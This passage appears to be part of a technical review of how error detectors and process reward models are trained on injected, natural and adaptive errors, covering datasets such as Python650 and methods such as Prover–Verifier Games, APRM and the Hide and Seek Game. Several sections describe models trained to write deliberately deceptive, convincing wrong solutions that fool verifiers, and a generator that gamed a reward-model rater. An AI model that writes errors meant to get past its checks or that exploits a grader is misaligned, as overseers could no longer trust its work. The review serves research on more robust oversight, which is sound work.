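| Modified TheoremQA | 95 | GPT-4 corrupts solutions by experts | The researchers review and revise every one |
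| Adversarial MedQA | 319 | GPT-4 answers medical questions, most of them wrongly | Two clinicians assess each answer |
| CELS | 452 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argue for both sides of a question | At least two experts check every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 | GPT-4 drafts a deceptive solution to a science question | Experts revise most of the drafts |
| Python650 | 648 | GPT-4 inserts a subtle bug | Two programmers judge each program |

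Only Adversarial MedQA consists entirely of errors from honest attempts. In CELS, which covers law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, a model had to defend an assigned answer even when that answer was wrong. This setup resembles a misleading context more than an honest attempt.

The experts contributed most to the errors in GPQA Diamond Plus. They were asked for flaws that would fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the internet. Each solution also had to have a clear first error and reach a wrong answer. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts and accepted the other 33. Their changes should make the errors less dependent on GPT-4's habits, though the errors may still reflect the experts' own.

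More demanding errors may also be harder to label. As a check on the labels, a language model was given both the correct and the flawed solution and asked to find the first error. Its answer matched the recorded location in 93% of cases in Modified TheoremQA, but only 74% in GPQA Diamond Plus. The two datasets also contain different questions, so the experts' revisions may not explain the gap.

The medical answers show how hard it can be to label natural errors. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician agreed with the official answer, and the builders left those out of their main results. On the rest, a single clinician detected 44% of the flawed answers and approved 92% of the correct ones. Nearly all the language models tested did better.

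The stealth of the bugs in Python650 depends heavily on the detector. The dataset includes only bugs that GPT-4 missed when asked to look for them, so their stealth was 100% for GPT-4 with that prompt, but human programmers classified about 98% of the programs correctly. Programmers can check a program by running it, which clinicians can't do with a diagnosis.

*FindTheFlaws* compares its expert-revised errors to earlier work at OpenAI. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into model-written code, and used the results to train models that write critiques. As with other kinds of injection, inserting a bug also provides its label, but each bug takes skilled work and reflects what the contractor considers subtle rather than what the model tends to get wrong. *FindTheFlaws* acknowledges that inserting flaws is always somewhat artificial.

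### A generator trained to go wrong, then frozen

*EULER* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write wrong solutions. It first has an ordinary model solve each problem several times, then sorts the solutions by final answer to get pairs of one wrong and one right solution to the same problem. It then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that normally trains a model to prefer better answers, but with the wrong solution as the preferred one.

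Let P(y) be the probability that the model being trained writes solution y, and P₀(y) the probability under a frozen copy of the original. Training reduces

−ln σ(r(wrong) − r(right)), where r(y) = β ln(P(y)/P₀(y)) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

At the start P equals P₀, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, if the wrong solution becomes twice as likely and the right one half as likely, the difference is ln 4 and the loss falls to 0.22. Comparing the model with the frozen copy discourages it from drifting toward nonsensical output.

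Once trained, the generator receives an ordinary request to solve the problem, with no mention of errors, so its solution cannot reveal an instruction to make one. In one problem, Paul has $15 and buys bread for $2, butter for $3 and juice for twice the price of the bread, which leaves him $6. A model prompted to be wrong solved this correctly, labelled its work "Correct solution", and then added a false answer of $0. The trained generator added up all three items to get $9, treated that as the price of the juice, and added the bread and butter again, which left $1.

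The evidence on how hard these errors are to notice is indirect. *EULER* measures perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model assigns lower probability, and reports lower perplexity for its errors than for prompted ones. Errors that a model assigns high probability should be harder for it to detect, as in the experiments on models that check their own work. But announcements like "Correct solution" in the prompted texts probably also raise their perplexity, regardless of the error.

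The main experiments train problem solvers, not detectors. Each solver learned from correct solutions by a larger model, with or without three wrong solutions in the prompt as examples to avoid. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of problems.

| Wrong solutions in training | Llama 3 8B, none at test | Llama 3 8B, three at test | Qwen2.5 7B, none at test | Qwen2.5 7B, three at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
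| None | 61.3 | – | 76.0 | – |
| From a direct prompt | 59.9 | 62.3 | 74.0 | 75.9 |
| From the trained generator | 61.2 | 64.1 | 76.1 | 78.6 |

The generator's errors were better than prompted ones in every comparison. But unless the solver was also shown wrong solutions at test time, training on them was no better than training on correct solutions alone. Nearly all the benefit came from showing the solver likely mistakes just before it answered.

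Training a generator doesn't guarantee variety either. In another example, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and she works 45 hours. Two of the three wrong solutions make the same mistake, paying her $10 an hour for all 45 hours. The third adds the two hourly rates and then gets the multiplication wrong. The final answer is enough to tell that each solution is wrong, but a detector that has to locate errors would need further labels.

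### Bugs as side effects

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane and colleagues compare bugs that a coding agent caused by accident while adding features with bugs that the same agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, inserted on purpose. The table also includes real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software. Percentages show how many of the bugs each model repaired.

| | Deliberate bugs | Side-effect bugs | Real issues |
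|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed, on average | 1.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Length of the change, in tokens | 435 | 4,376 | 394 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 41% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 53% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 19% | 29% |

Sonwane and colleagues argue that side-effect bugs are closer to real ones, and a classification by type supports this. Most of the deliberate bugs fall into two categories, inconsistent state and data that several parts of a program share and alter. However, the prompt for deliberate bugs included such errors as examples, among them "global state pollution" and lists shared between objects. The result shows that this prompt reduced diversity, but a prompt with other examples might have produced a different mix.

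The deliberate bugs are more realistic in size than the side-effect bugs. The changes behind the side-effect bugs are about eleven times as long as those for real issues because they include a whole new feature. This may be why the side-effect bugs are hard to repair, though GPT-4o repaired more of them than of the deliberate bugs.

A failing test shows that the software is broken, but not which of several hundred changed lines is at fault, so someone training a detector to locate bugs would have to identify the faulty lines. The builder also can't choose the type of bug, although Sonwane and colleagues suggest steering the agent towards certain areas. They also expect the method to yield fewer bugs as agents improve and stop breaking tests.

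### Equal numbers of injected and natural errors

None of these studies compares the same detector trained on injected errors, on an equal number of natural errors, and on a mixture of the two. *BugPilot* makes the closest equal-size comparison, but for repairing bugs rather than detecting them. Sonwane and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,600 successful repairs by Claude Sonnet 4. They then added 1,200 more repairs from one source at a time and tested each version on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

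| Source of the additional bugs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Deliberate insertion by an agent | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith, which uses rules and model rewrites | 50.5% |
| Reversed edits by human programmers | 50.7% |
| Side effects of adding features | 51.9% |

The order is what critics of injected errors would predict, but the differences are small. Human edits beat deliberate bugs by about four tasks out of 500, and side-effect bugs beat them by about ten. In a 14-billion-parameter model, adding the side-effect bugs lowered the result from 41.1% to 40.4%. Using only successful repairs also excludes the bugs Claude couldn't fix, including more than half of the side-effect bugs.

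For detectors, the nearest evidence is still the experiment by He and colleagues, who got better results when the second phase of training used real bugs instead of injected ones. A similar experiment for mathematics would be easy to design. A researcher could take wrong solutions from PRM800K, inject the same number of errors into correct solutions to the same problems, and have people check both sets of labels. One copy of a model would then train on the natural errors, a second on the injected errors, and a third on half of each set, with the same correct solutions for all three. The three copies could be tested on *ProcessBench*, since its errors come from other models.

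A builder with a limited budget would also want to compare natural and injected errors at equal cost. *MathDebugger* paid $8 per item for annotation. At that price, $8,000 buys labels for 1,000 natural solutions, while an injection program can produce many times that number for almost nothing. Training on natural errors could easily produce a better detector when the two datasets are the same size, but a worse one when they cost the same.

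## Errors that adapt to the detector

The fifth premise of the argument against static datasets concerns adaptive error sources, whose errors change in response to the detector.

Some sources of errors are designed to adapt to the detector, such as a generator model trained to get errors past it. Others adapt without anyone intending it, such as the proof-writing model in the training loop of *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

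### Adaptive and difficult errors

Errors can be difficult without being adaptive. The bugs in Python650 are difficult because the dataset includes only those that GPT-4 missed, but every later detector will face the same bugs. An adaptive source changes its errors in response to the detector, and it can start with errors that any detector would catch.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of calculation errors and 30% of wrongly taken averages. On a fixed test with equal numbers of both, its recall is 60%. A source that adapts to the detector will produce only wrongly taken averages, and recall on its errors will be 30%. The builders retrain the detector until it catches 85% of wrongly taken averages, but it now catches only 50% of calculation errors. Recall on the fixed test rises to 67.5%. The adaptive source switches to calculation errors, and recall on its errors is 50%.

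If rᵢ is the recall on error type i and pᵢ is that type's share of the fixed test, then

recall on a fixed source = Σ pᵢrᵢ

recall on a fully adaptive source = the smallest rᵢ

Real generators don't reach this minimum, because they exploit only the weaknesses they happen to find. But the formula shows why a detector with a good average can still perform poorly against a source that adapts.

### Prover–Verifier Games

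*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of the recent systems, was instead meant to get a large language model to write solutions that a weaker reader could check. It used grade-school math problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family, a larger "prover" that writes solutions and a smaller "verifier" that scores them.

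Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a balanced mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier in one of two roles, chosen at random. In the helpful role, the reward is highest for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are incorrect and convincing. Matching the role always counts for more than convincing the verifier, so in the sneaky role a convincing correct solution gets less reward than an unconvincing incorrect one.

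Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, including with attacks different from those in its training. The sneaky prover's flaws became subtler, and GPT-4 judged more of its steps to be correct. The prover had trained only against a small model, but people working under time pressure were also less accurate at judging its solutions, so errors that had adapted to one detector were also harder for a very different one to catch.

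The verifier's improvement is some evidence for adaptive training, but later verifiers had also seen solutions from more rounds, and more data of the original kind might have helped too. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

### The reward table of APRM

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which later appeared at the ICML 2026 conference, Juneja and colleagues apply the idea to single steps. A generator receives a correct step and rewrites it. A PRM then judges the result. The trained PRM is called APRM, and the generator's reward is as follows:

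| What the generator writes | Reward |
|---|---|
| An error that the PRM misses | +1 |
| An error that the PRM detects | 0 |
| No error | −1 |

Without the last row, the generator could "fool" the PRM by writing correct steps, which a good PRM accepts. If w is the chance that a rewritten step is wrong, and u the chance that the PRM misses a wrong one, the average reward is

wu − (1 − w)

A crude error that is always wrong and gets past the PRM 10% of the time receives an average reward of 0.10. A subtle rewrite that is wrong 70% of the time, and gets past the PRM in 60% of those cases, receives 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, where 0.30 is the penalty for the 30% of rewrites that aren't wrong. With this penalty, the generator gains little from writing subtle errors instead of crude ones until it can write them reliably.

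The PRM trains on an equal mix of correct steps and generated errors. The errors come from both current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM doesn't lose the ability to detect older kinds of errors, unlike the detector in the example above.

One published example follows the generator over 3,000 training steps on a single problem. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd faces double, and if it is even, all even faces halve. The task is to find the chance of rolling a 2 on the second roll.

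| Training step | The generator's error |
|---|---|
| 500 | Says that the die has three odd faces instead of two |
| 1,000 | Doubles every face after an odd roll, not only the odd ones |
| 3,000 | Finds the chances of a 2 correctly in both cases (1/3 and 1/6), then takes their plain mean, 1/4 |

The last error is the same as in the £0.60 solution to the shop problem. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is a weighted mean, 2/9. The generator ignored the weights without being given a rule to do so, and every calculation it wrote is correct.

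This is one example, chosen for illustration, though it supports critics of static errors. Juneja and colleagues don't report how the mix of error types changed over training. The last error may not replace the same step as the first two. It is nearly twice as long as the printed correct step, and as a rewrite of that step it would exceed their limit on how far a rewrite may depart from the original.

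### What APRM gains over fixed training data

The main test measures how much a PRM helps a solver. The solver writes up to five versions of each step, and the PRM guides the choice among them. The best competitor, ReST-MCTS, has no adaptive generator and trains its PRM on labels from a tree search over possible solutions. The figures are plain averages over five mathematics benchmarks, recomputed from the published results.

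| Solver | With ReST-MCTS | With APRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7% | 83.3% | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.9% | 81.8% | 1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.0% | 52.9% | 1.8 |

The average gain is 2.3 points, not the 3.4 that Juneja and colleagues claim. Part of the difference probably comes from a misprint, since the 72.6 average printed for ReST-MCTS with Gemma-3-27B should apparently be 82.6. Most of their averages give larger benchmarks more weight, which is reasonable.

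The correction weakens their argument that PRMs trained on fixed data fall behind as solvers get stronger. Their main evidence is that ReST-MCTS did 7.6 points worse than a prompting method with Gemma-3-27B, but with the corrected figure it did 2.4 points better.

APRM's gains come from unfamiliar problems. On MATH500, which resembles the training data, it was slightly worse on average than ReST-MCTS. On OlympiadBench, it was 5.2 points better on average, with gains for all four solvers. This fits the view that training on adaptive errors generalizes better, though a PRM that helps a solver choose isn't necessarily better at finding errors. Juneja and colleagues also compare the PRMs with human labels on part of PRM800K and report that APRM had the highest precision and recall.

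Another experiment comes closer to the fifth premise. It trained Gemma-3-12B with each PRM's scores as part of the reward, so that the solver could adapt to the PRM's weaknesses. The solver averaged 56.9% after training with APRM and 52.5% with ReST-MCTS, a lead of 4.4 points. The lead was only 1.8 points when the same solver used the PRMs just to choose among steps. One would expect the lead to be larger after training if APRM had fewer weaknesses to exploit. However, the reward also included whether the final answer was correct, which limits how much the solver could gain by exploiting either PRM's weaknesses.

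### Fixed hard negatives

Comparing fixed and adaptive errors requires two detectors that differ only in which kind they were trained on. The closest baseline in the APRM results is "Hard Neg.", which appears only for Gemma-3-27B. Its name suggests a PRM trained on difficult but fixed errors.

| What guides Gemma-3-27B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common of five answers | 51.9% |
| ARM, trained on errors found by attacking other PRMs | 59.9% |
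| Hard Neg. | 76.2% |
| ReST-MCTS | 79.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B judging its own steps | 80.7% |
| APRM | 81.8% |

APRM beat Hard Neg. by 5.6 points. (The printed averages differ by 9 points, but only APRM's is weighted by benchmark size.) This result is hard to interpret because the list of baselines omits where the hard negatives came from, how many there were, and whether they had the same labels as APRM's.

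ARM's result also shows that an adversarial method can do badly. ARM is based on *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which searches for bad responses that a reward model scores highly. Juneja and colleagues adapted this to steps by training two PRMs on PRM800K and collecting outputs with high but unusually variable scores. Bukharin's team designed the method for scoring whole responses, so the low result may reflect a poor fit to steps. Still, ReST-MCTS did 20 points better without any adversary, so the choice of adversarial method matters at least as much as whether one is used.

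The judge in the table is an untrained model. Its unweighted average is only 1.1 points below APRM's, but the gap is 4.8 points when larger benchmarks get more weight.

### The Hide and Seek Game

Zou and colleagues' alternative to static errors is the Hide and Seek Game, a system with three roles. Sneaky receives a problem and writes a solution with a hidden error. Diagnosis receives that solution and the reference answer, and reports what is wrong. A correction model, whose weights stay fixed, then uses the report to try to repair the solution. Sneaky and Diagnosis are the same copy of Qwen3-4B with different prompts.

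All the rewards use one formula, which combines a main goal m with a secondary goal s:

R(m, s) = max(m, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4s)

The secondary goal can change the reward by at most 40%, and the floor of 0.05 keeps some signal alive when the main goal fails. For Sneaky, the main goal is a wrong answer, and the secondary one is that both diagnosis and correction fail. For Diagnosis, the main goal is a right verdict on whether the solution is wrong, and the secondary one is a successful correction. Working through the nested formulas for outputs with the right format and length gives these rewards:

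| Outcome | Sneaky | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Error recognized, correction succeeds | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Error recognized, correction fails | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Error missed, correction succeeds anyway | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Error missed, correction fails | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Sneaky's reward for a correct solution is at most 0.05, so it gets most of its reward just for being wrong, even if the error is obvious. But training compares each solution with seven others for the same problem, and once all eight are wrong, their rewards can differ only by how well they hide the error. Diagnosis then trains on the solution with the highest reward of the eight.

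After 600 training steps, Zou and colleagues had Sneaky write wrong solutions to test problems from GSM8K, MATH and NuminaMath-TIR. Five models then tried to correct these solutions, once using their own diagnosis and once using a diagnosis from the trained Diagnosis role. The table shows their success rates, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | With its own diagnosis | With the trained diagnosis |
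|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.8% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 67.0% |

The trained diagnoses improved every model's score by 17 to 31 points. But when GPT-4o compared the trained diagnosis of each error with its own, it rated most pairs a tie. On the 94 problems from NuminaMath-TIR, it rated the trained diagnosis better in 30 cases, its own better in 5, and the two equal in 59.

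### Stealth and trivial errors

Zou and colleagues trained two other generators to test whether the game made errors stealthier. They rewarded one for fooling a rater, a published reward model that scores answers, and the other only for being wrong. They measured stealth by the share of errors that the five models failed to correct.

They also counted two kinds of trivial error. In a *result shift*, the reasoning is correct but the final answer isn't. For example, a solver finds an average of £0.40 and then writes "so the answer is £0.60". In *explicit contamination*, the solution contains an open hint or a blatant mistake, such as "here we ignore the quantities on purpose".

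| How the generator trained | Errors not corrected | Trivial errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek Game | 56.2% | 7.4% |
| Reward for fooling a rater | 38.5% | At least 94.6% |
| Reward for being wrong | 27.4% | Nearly half |

The second row shows how adaptation can go wrong. The rater tended to give high scores to solutions that included an admission of their mistake, or that were correct at first and wrong afterwards. The generator learned to write such solutions, and 94.6% of its errors were explicit contamination. It had adapted to its detector, but the weakness it found was not useful for training a better one.

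Zou and colleagues attribute the ranking to trivial errors, but the table only partly supports this. The generator that trained against the rater made about twice as many trivial errors as the generator in the last row, yet its errors were harder to correct. Something else must affect how hard an error is to correct, perhaps the difficulty of recovering the right solution after a confusing one.

The second row also represents Prover–Verifier Games imperfectly. Kirchner and colleagues retrain their verifier in every round, so it can learn to reject admissions of error, while Zou and colleagues don't describe retraining the rater. The comparison may therefore show the benefit of a detector that adapts rather than of the Hide and Seek design in particular.

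### A diagnoser that knows the answer

These results are weak evidence about error detection, mainly because Diagnosis receives the reference answer. It can reach the right verdict on the £0.60 solution by comparing that figure with the reference answer of £0.40, without reading the steps. Only its explanation requires any understanding. In ordinary use there is no reference answer, and determining whether a solution contains an error is most of the task.

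The reference answer can also leak into the diagnosis. The diagnosing model is rewarded more when the correction succeeds, so the easiest way to help is to include the right answer, unless the format rules forbid it. If it always did so, nearly every correction should succeed, but on MATH only 52% to 57% did. Partial leaks would still inflate the results. On GSM8K, the success rate with trained diagnoses was 80% to 83% for all five models, from Qwen3-4B to DeepSeek V3, which suggests that the diagnoses contained most of what the models needed.

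The test errors also favour the trained diagnoser. They come from the generator it trained with, which shares its weights. Zou and colleagues then chose the version of the system whose errors were corrected least often, so the other models faced errors selected for being hard to repair. These experiments don't test whether the trained diagnoser would do better on natural errors, such as those in *ProcessBench*.

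Every test solution was meant to be wrong, so the experiments give no false-alarm rate. None of the comparisons includes a detector trained on static injected errors. The five models that Zou and colleagues compare with Diagnosis had no special training in diagnosis, and the other two training methods produce generators rather than detectors. Their case against static errors therefore still depends on *Putnam-AXIOM*, which tested problem solving. The experiments do show that a generator trained against a diagnoser writes errors that are harder to repair and much less likely to be trivial than those from a generator trained only to be wrong.

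Zou and colleagues have released their errors and diagnoses as a dataset, which is now as static as the others. Its errors adapted to one small model in 2025 and won't adapt to any other model.

### A critic before and after the game

A better test starts with a detector trained on fixed errors, adds adaptive errors to its training, and measures how its performance on natural errors changes. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. Its critic, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, was first trained on about 21,800 critiques of correct and incorrect steps in PRM800K, then for two rounds against a generator that turns correct steps into wrong ones. The winner of each contest gets a reward of +1 and the loser gets −1.

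During this training, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on *ProcessBench* and from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K. The errors in both datasets are natural, so what the critic learned from constructed errors carried over to real ones. This is stronger evidence for adaptive errors than the Hide and Seek results.

The critic's improvement over the two rounds may not come from adaptation, because those rounds also gave it more examples, from solvers of several model families, and used a different training method. A control would train a second critic for the same number of rounds on errors from the first version of the generator. If that critic improved just as much, the benefit would come from more data and not from the generator adapting to the critic.

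Errors may not need to adapt to the latest detector to be useful for training. After the first round, the new generator was weaker than the new critic, so most contests between them would have been one-sided. Chen and colleagues therefore had the new generator compete against the original critic, and used those contests to train the critic further. They report that this more balanced game helped. The errors that produced the final improvement were thus chosen by their effect on an outdated detector.

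### Training that goes in circles

When two models train against each other, neither has a fixed target, and both can keep changing without either improving. In a standard example, one player chooses x to make the product xy small, while the other chooses y to make it large. The only stable point is x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly take small steps in the direction that currently helps them, they spiral away from that point. With a step size of 0.1, after 500 steps they are 12 times as far from it as when they started.

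APRM uses optimistic gradient descent-ascent to prevent this. Each player moves by twice its current preferred change minus the previous one, which roughly anticipates the opponent's next move. In the example with x and y, this brings the players to about 8% of their starting distance after 500 steps. The published proof that APRM's training converges requires a stronger condition than the example meets. Juneja and colleagues leave the behaviour of large-scale training to future work.

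The table shows how much such safeguards affected the average accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B on three benchmarks in their experiments. "Entropy bonus" is an extra reward that encourages the generator to vary its errors.

| PRM | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| APRM | 84.7% |
| APRM without the entropy bonus | 80.4% |
| APRM without the optimistic method | 78.7% |
| APRM without either | 77.9% |
| ReST-MCTS, no adversary | 81.3% |

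With either of the two safeguards removed, APRM did worse than the PRM that had no adversary. A carelessly set up game may therefore produce a worse detector than a fixed dataset would. The extra computing time is a smaller concern, since APRM took 72 GPU hours to train and ReST-MCTS took 60.

Prover–Verifier Games have had trouble with stability too. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the prover's job between a solver, which only has to be correct, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. It reports stable training and no legibility tax. These results solve a problem for people who want readable solutions, but they don't show whether the resulting verifier is better at catching natural errors.

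### Collapse onto a few tricks

Once a generator finds one kind of error that succeeds, training does little to push it toward others. Nearly all the errors from the generator that learned to fool the rater were of one kind, so they lacked the diversity that dynamic errors were supposed to provide.

Juneja and colleagues argue that APRM's generator can't collapse, because it pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If π₀(a) is the original probability of trick a, and V(a) is the average reward it earns, then the best the generator can do is to use the trick with probability

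π(a) = π₀(a) exp(V(a)/τ) / Z

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. No trick that started with a positive probability can fall to exactly zero, which is what they prove.

But a positive probability can still be tiny. Suppose two tricks start out equally likely, and one gets past the PRM 60% of the time and the other 50%. With τ = 0.01, as in APRM's settings, the generator would use the better trick about 22,000 times as often. The separate entropy bonus would reduce this to about 150 times. In practice, the PRM would learn to catch the favoured trick and the generator would switch to another, so the variety has to come from the PRM's improvement rather than from the penalty. Training on errors from earlier generators also helps, because the PRM then sees both old and new tricks.

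Other systems are designed to limit collapse. The generator in *SPC* must first select one of five types of error, and the correct steps it rewrites come from many solvers. Restricting it to five types brings back some of the limits of prompted injection, since it can only produce errors that fit them. None of the four games includes a count of natural error types to compare with its own, so their coverage is as uncertain as that of most static datasets.

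### Deciding what counts as an error

Every game needs an independent check on whether the generator's output is wrong. If the detector did the checking, any error it missed would be counted as correct output. People would be too slow, so each game uses an automatic test.

| Game | When the output counts as wrong | Errors that the test overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Prover–Verifier Games | The final answer is wrong | Faulty steps that lead to a right answer |
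| Hide and Seek Game | The final answer is wrong | The same |
| *SPC* | A solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the new one | Errors that a solver sometimes repairs |
| APRM | The new step differs in value from the correct one, or fails other automatic checks | Bad reasoning that leaves the value unchanged |

These tests have the same weaknesses as the filters and sampled labels used for static data, but a generator makes the weaknesses worse by searching for them. Suppose a generator writes 900 wrong steps and 100 correct ones, and the referee mislabels 10 of the correct steps as errors. If the detector accepts all the correct steps and misses half of the real errors, the generator gets 450 genuine successes and 10 false ones. Once the detector misses only 5% of real errors, the generator gets 45 genuine successes and the same 10 false ones, so 18%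 of the "undetected errors" are actually correct steps. As the detector improves, more of the generator's reward comes from writing correct steps that the referee mislabels, and the detector increasingly learns to reject correct work.

In APRM, such a step could be quite ordinary. If the correct first step of the shop problem is that the pencils brought in £6, a generator might instead write that the pens brought in £10. This is true and useful, but a simple comparison would label it an error because its value differs from the original step's.

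The opposite mistake, treating a wrong step as correct, may explain APRM's main weakness. Juneja and colleagues found that it often accepts a theorem used outside its conditions, the most common type of error in the count by Yoshida and colleagues. In one example, a solver tries to prove an inequality with a theorem that requires a certain function to be concave (its graph bends downwards). The function isn't concave everywhere, so the proof fails, although the inequality is true. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator is too small to write such errors. But a comparison of values would also miss them, because the conclusion is the same as in a valid proof. The generator would then lose a point for each one, as if it had written a correct step, and would learn to avoid them. Their list of checks includes one for the conditions of theorems, but no method for a program to carry it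 out on ordinary prose.

Even people find such errors hard to judge. Another solution that APRM wrongly accepted concerns the infinite sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n, where ⌊√n⌋ is √n rounded down. The solver uses a test that requires the signs to alternate from one term to the next to conclude that the sum converges. Here the signs come in runs of three minuses, five pluses, seven minuses and so on. Juneja and colleagues correctly point out that the test doesn't apply, but they wrongly add that the sum converges, though not absolutely. It diverges because each run adds up to slightly more than 2 in size, so the running total keeps swinging back and forth by about 2.
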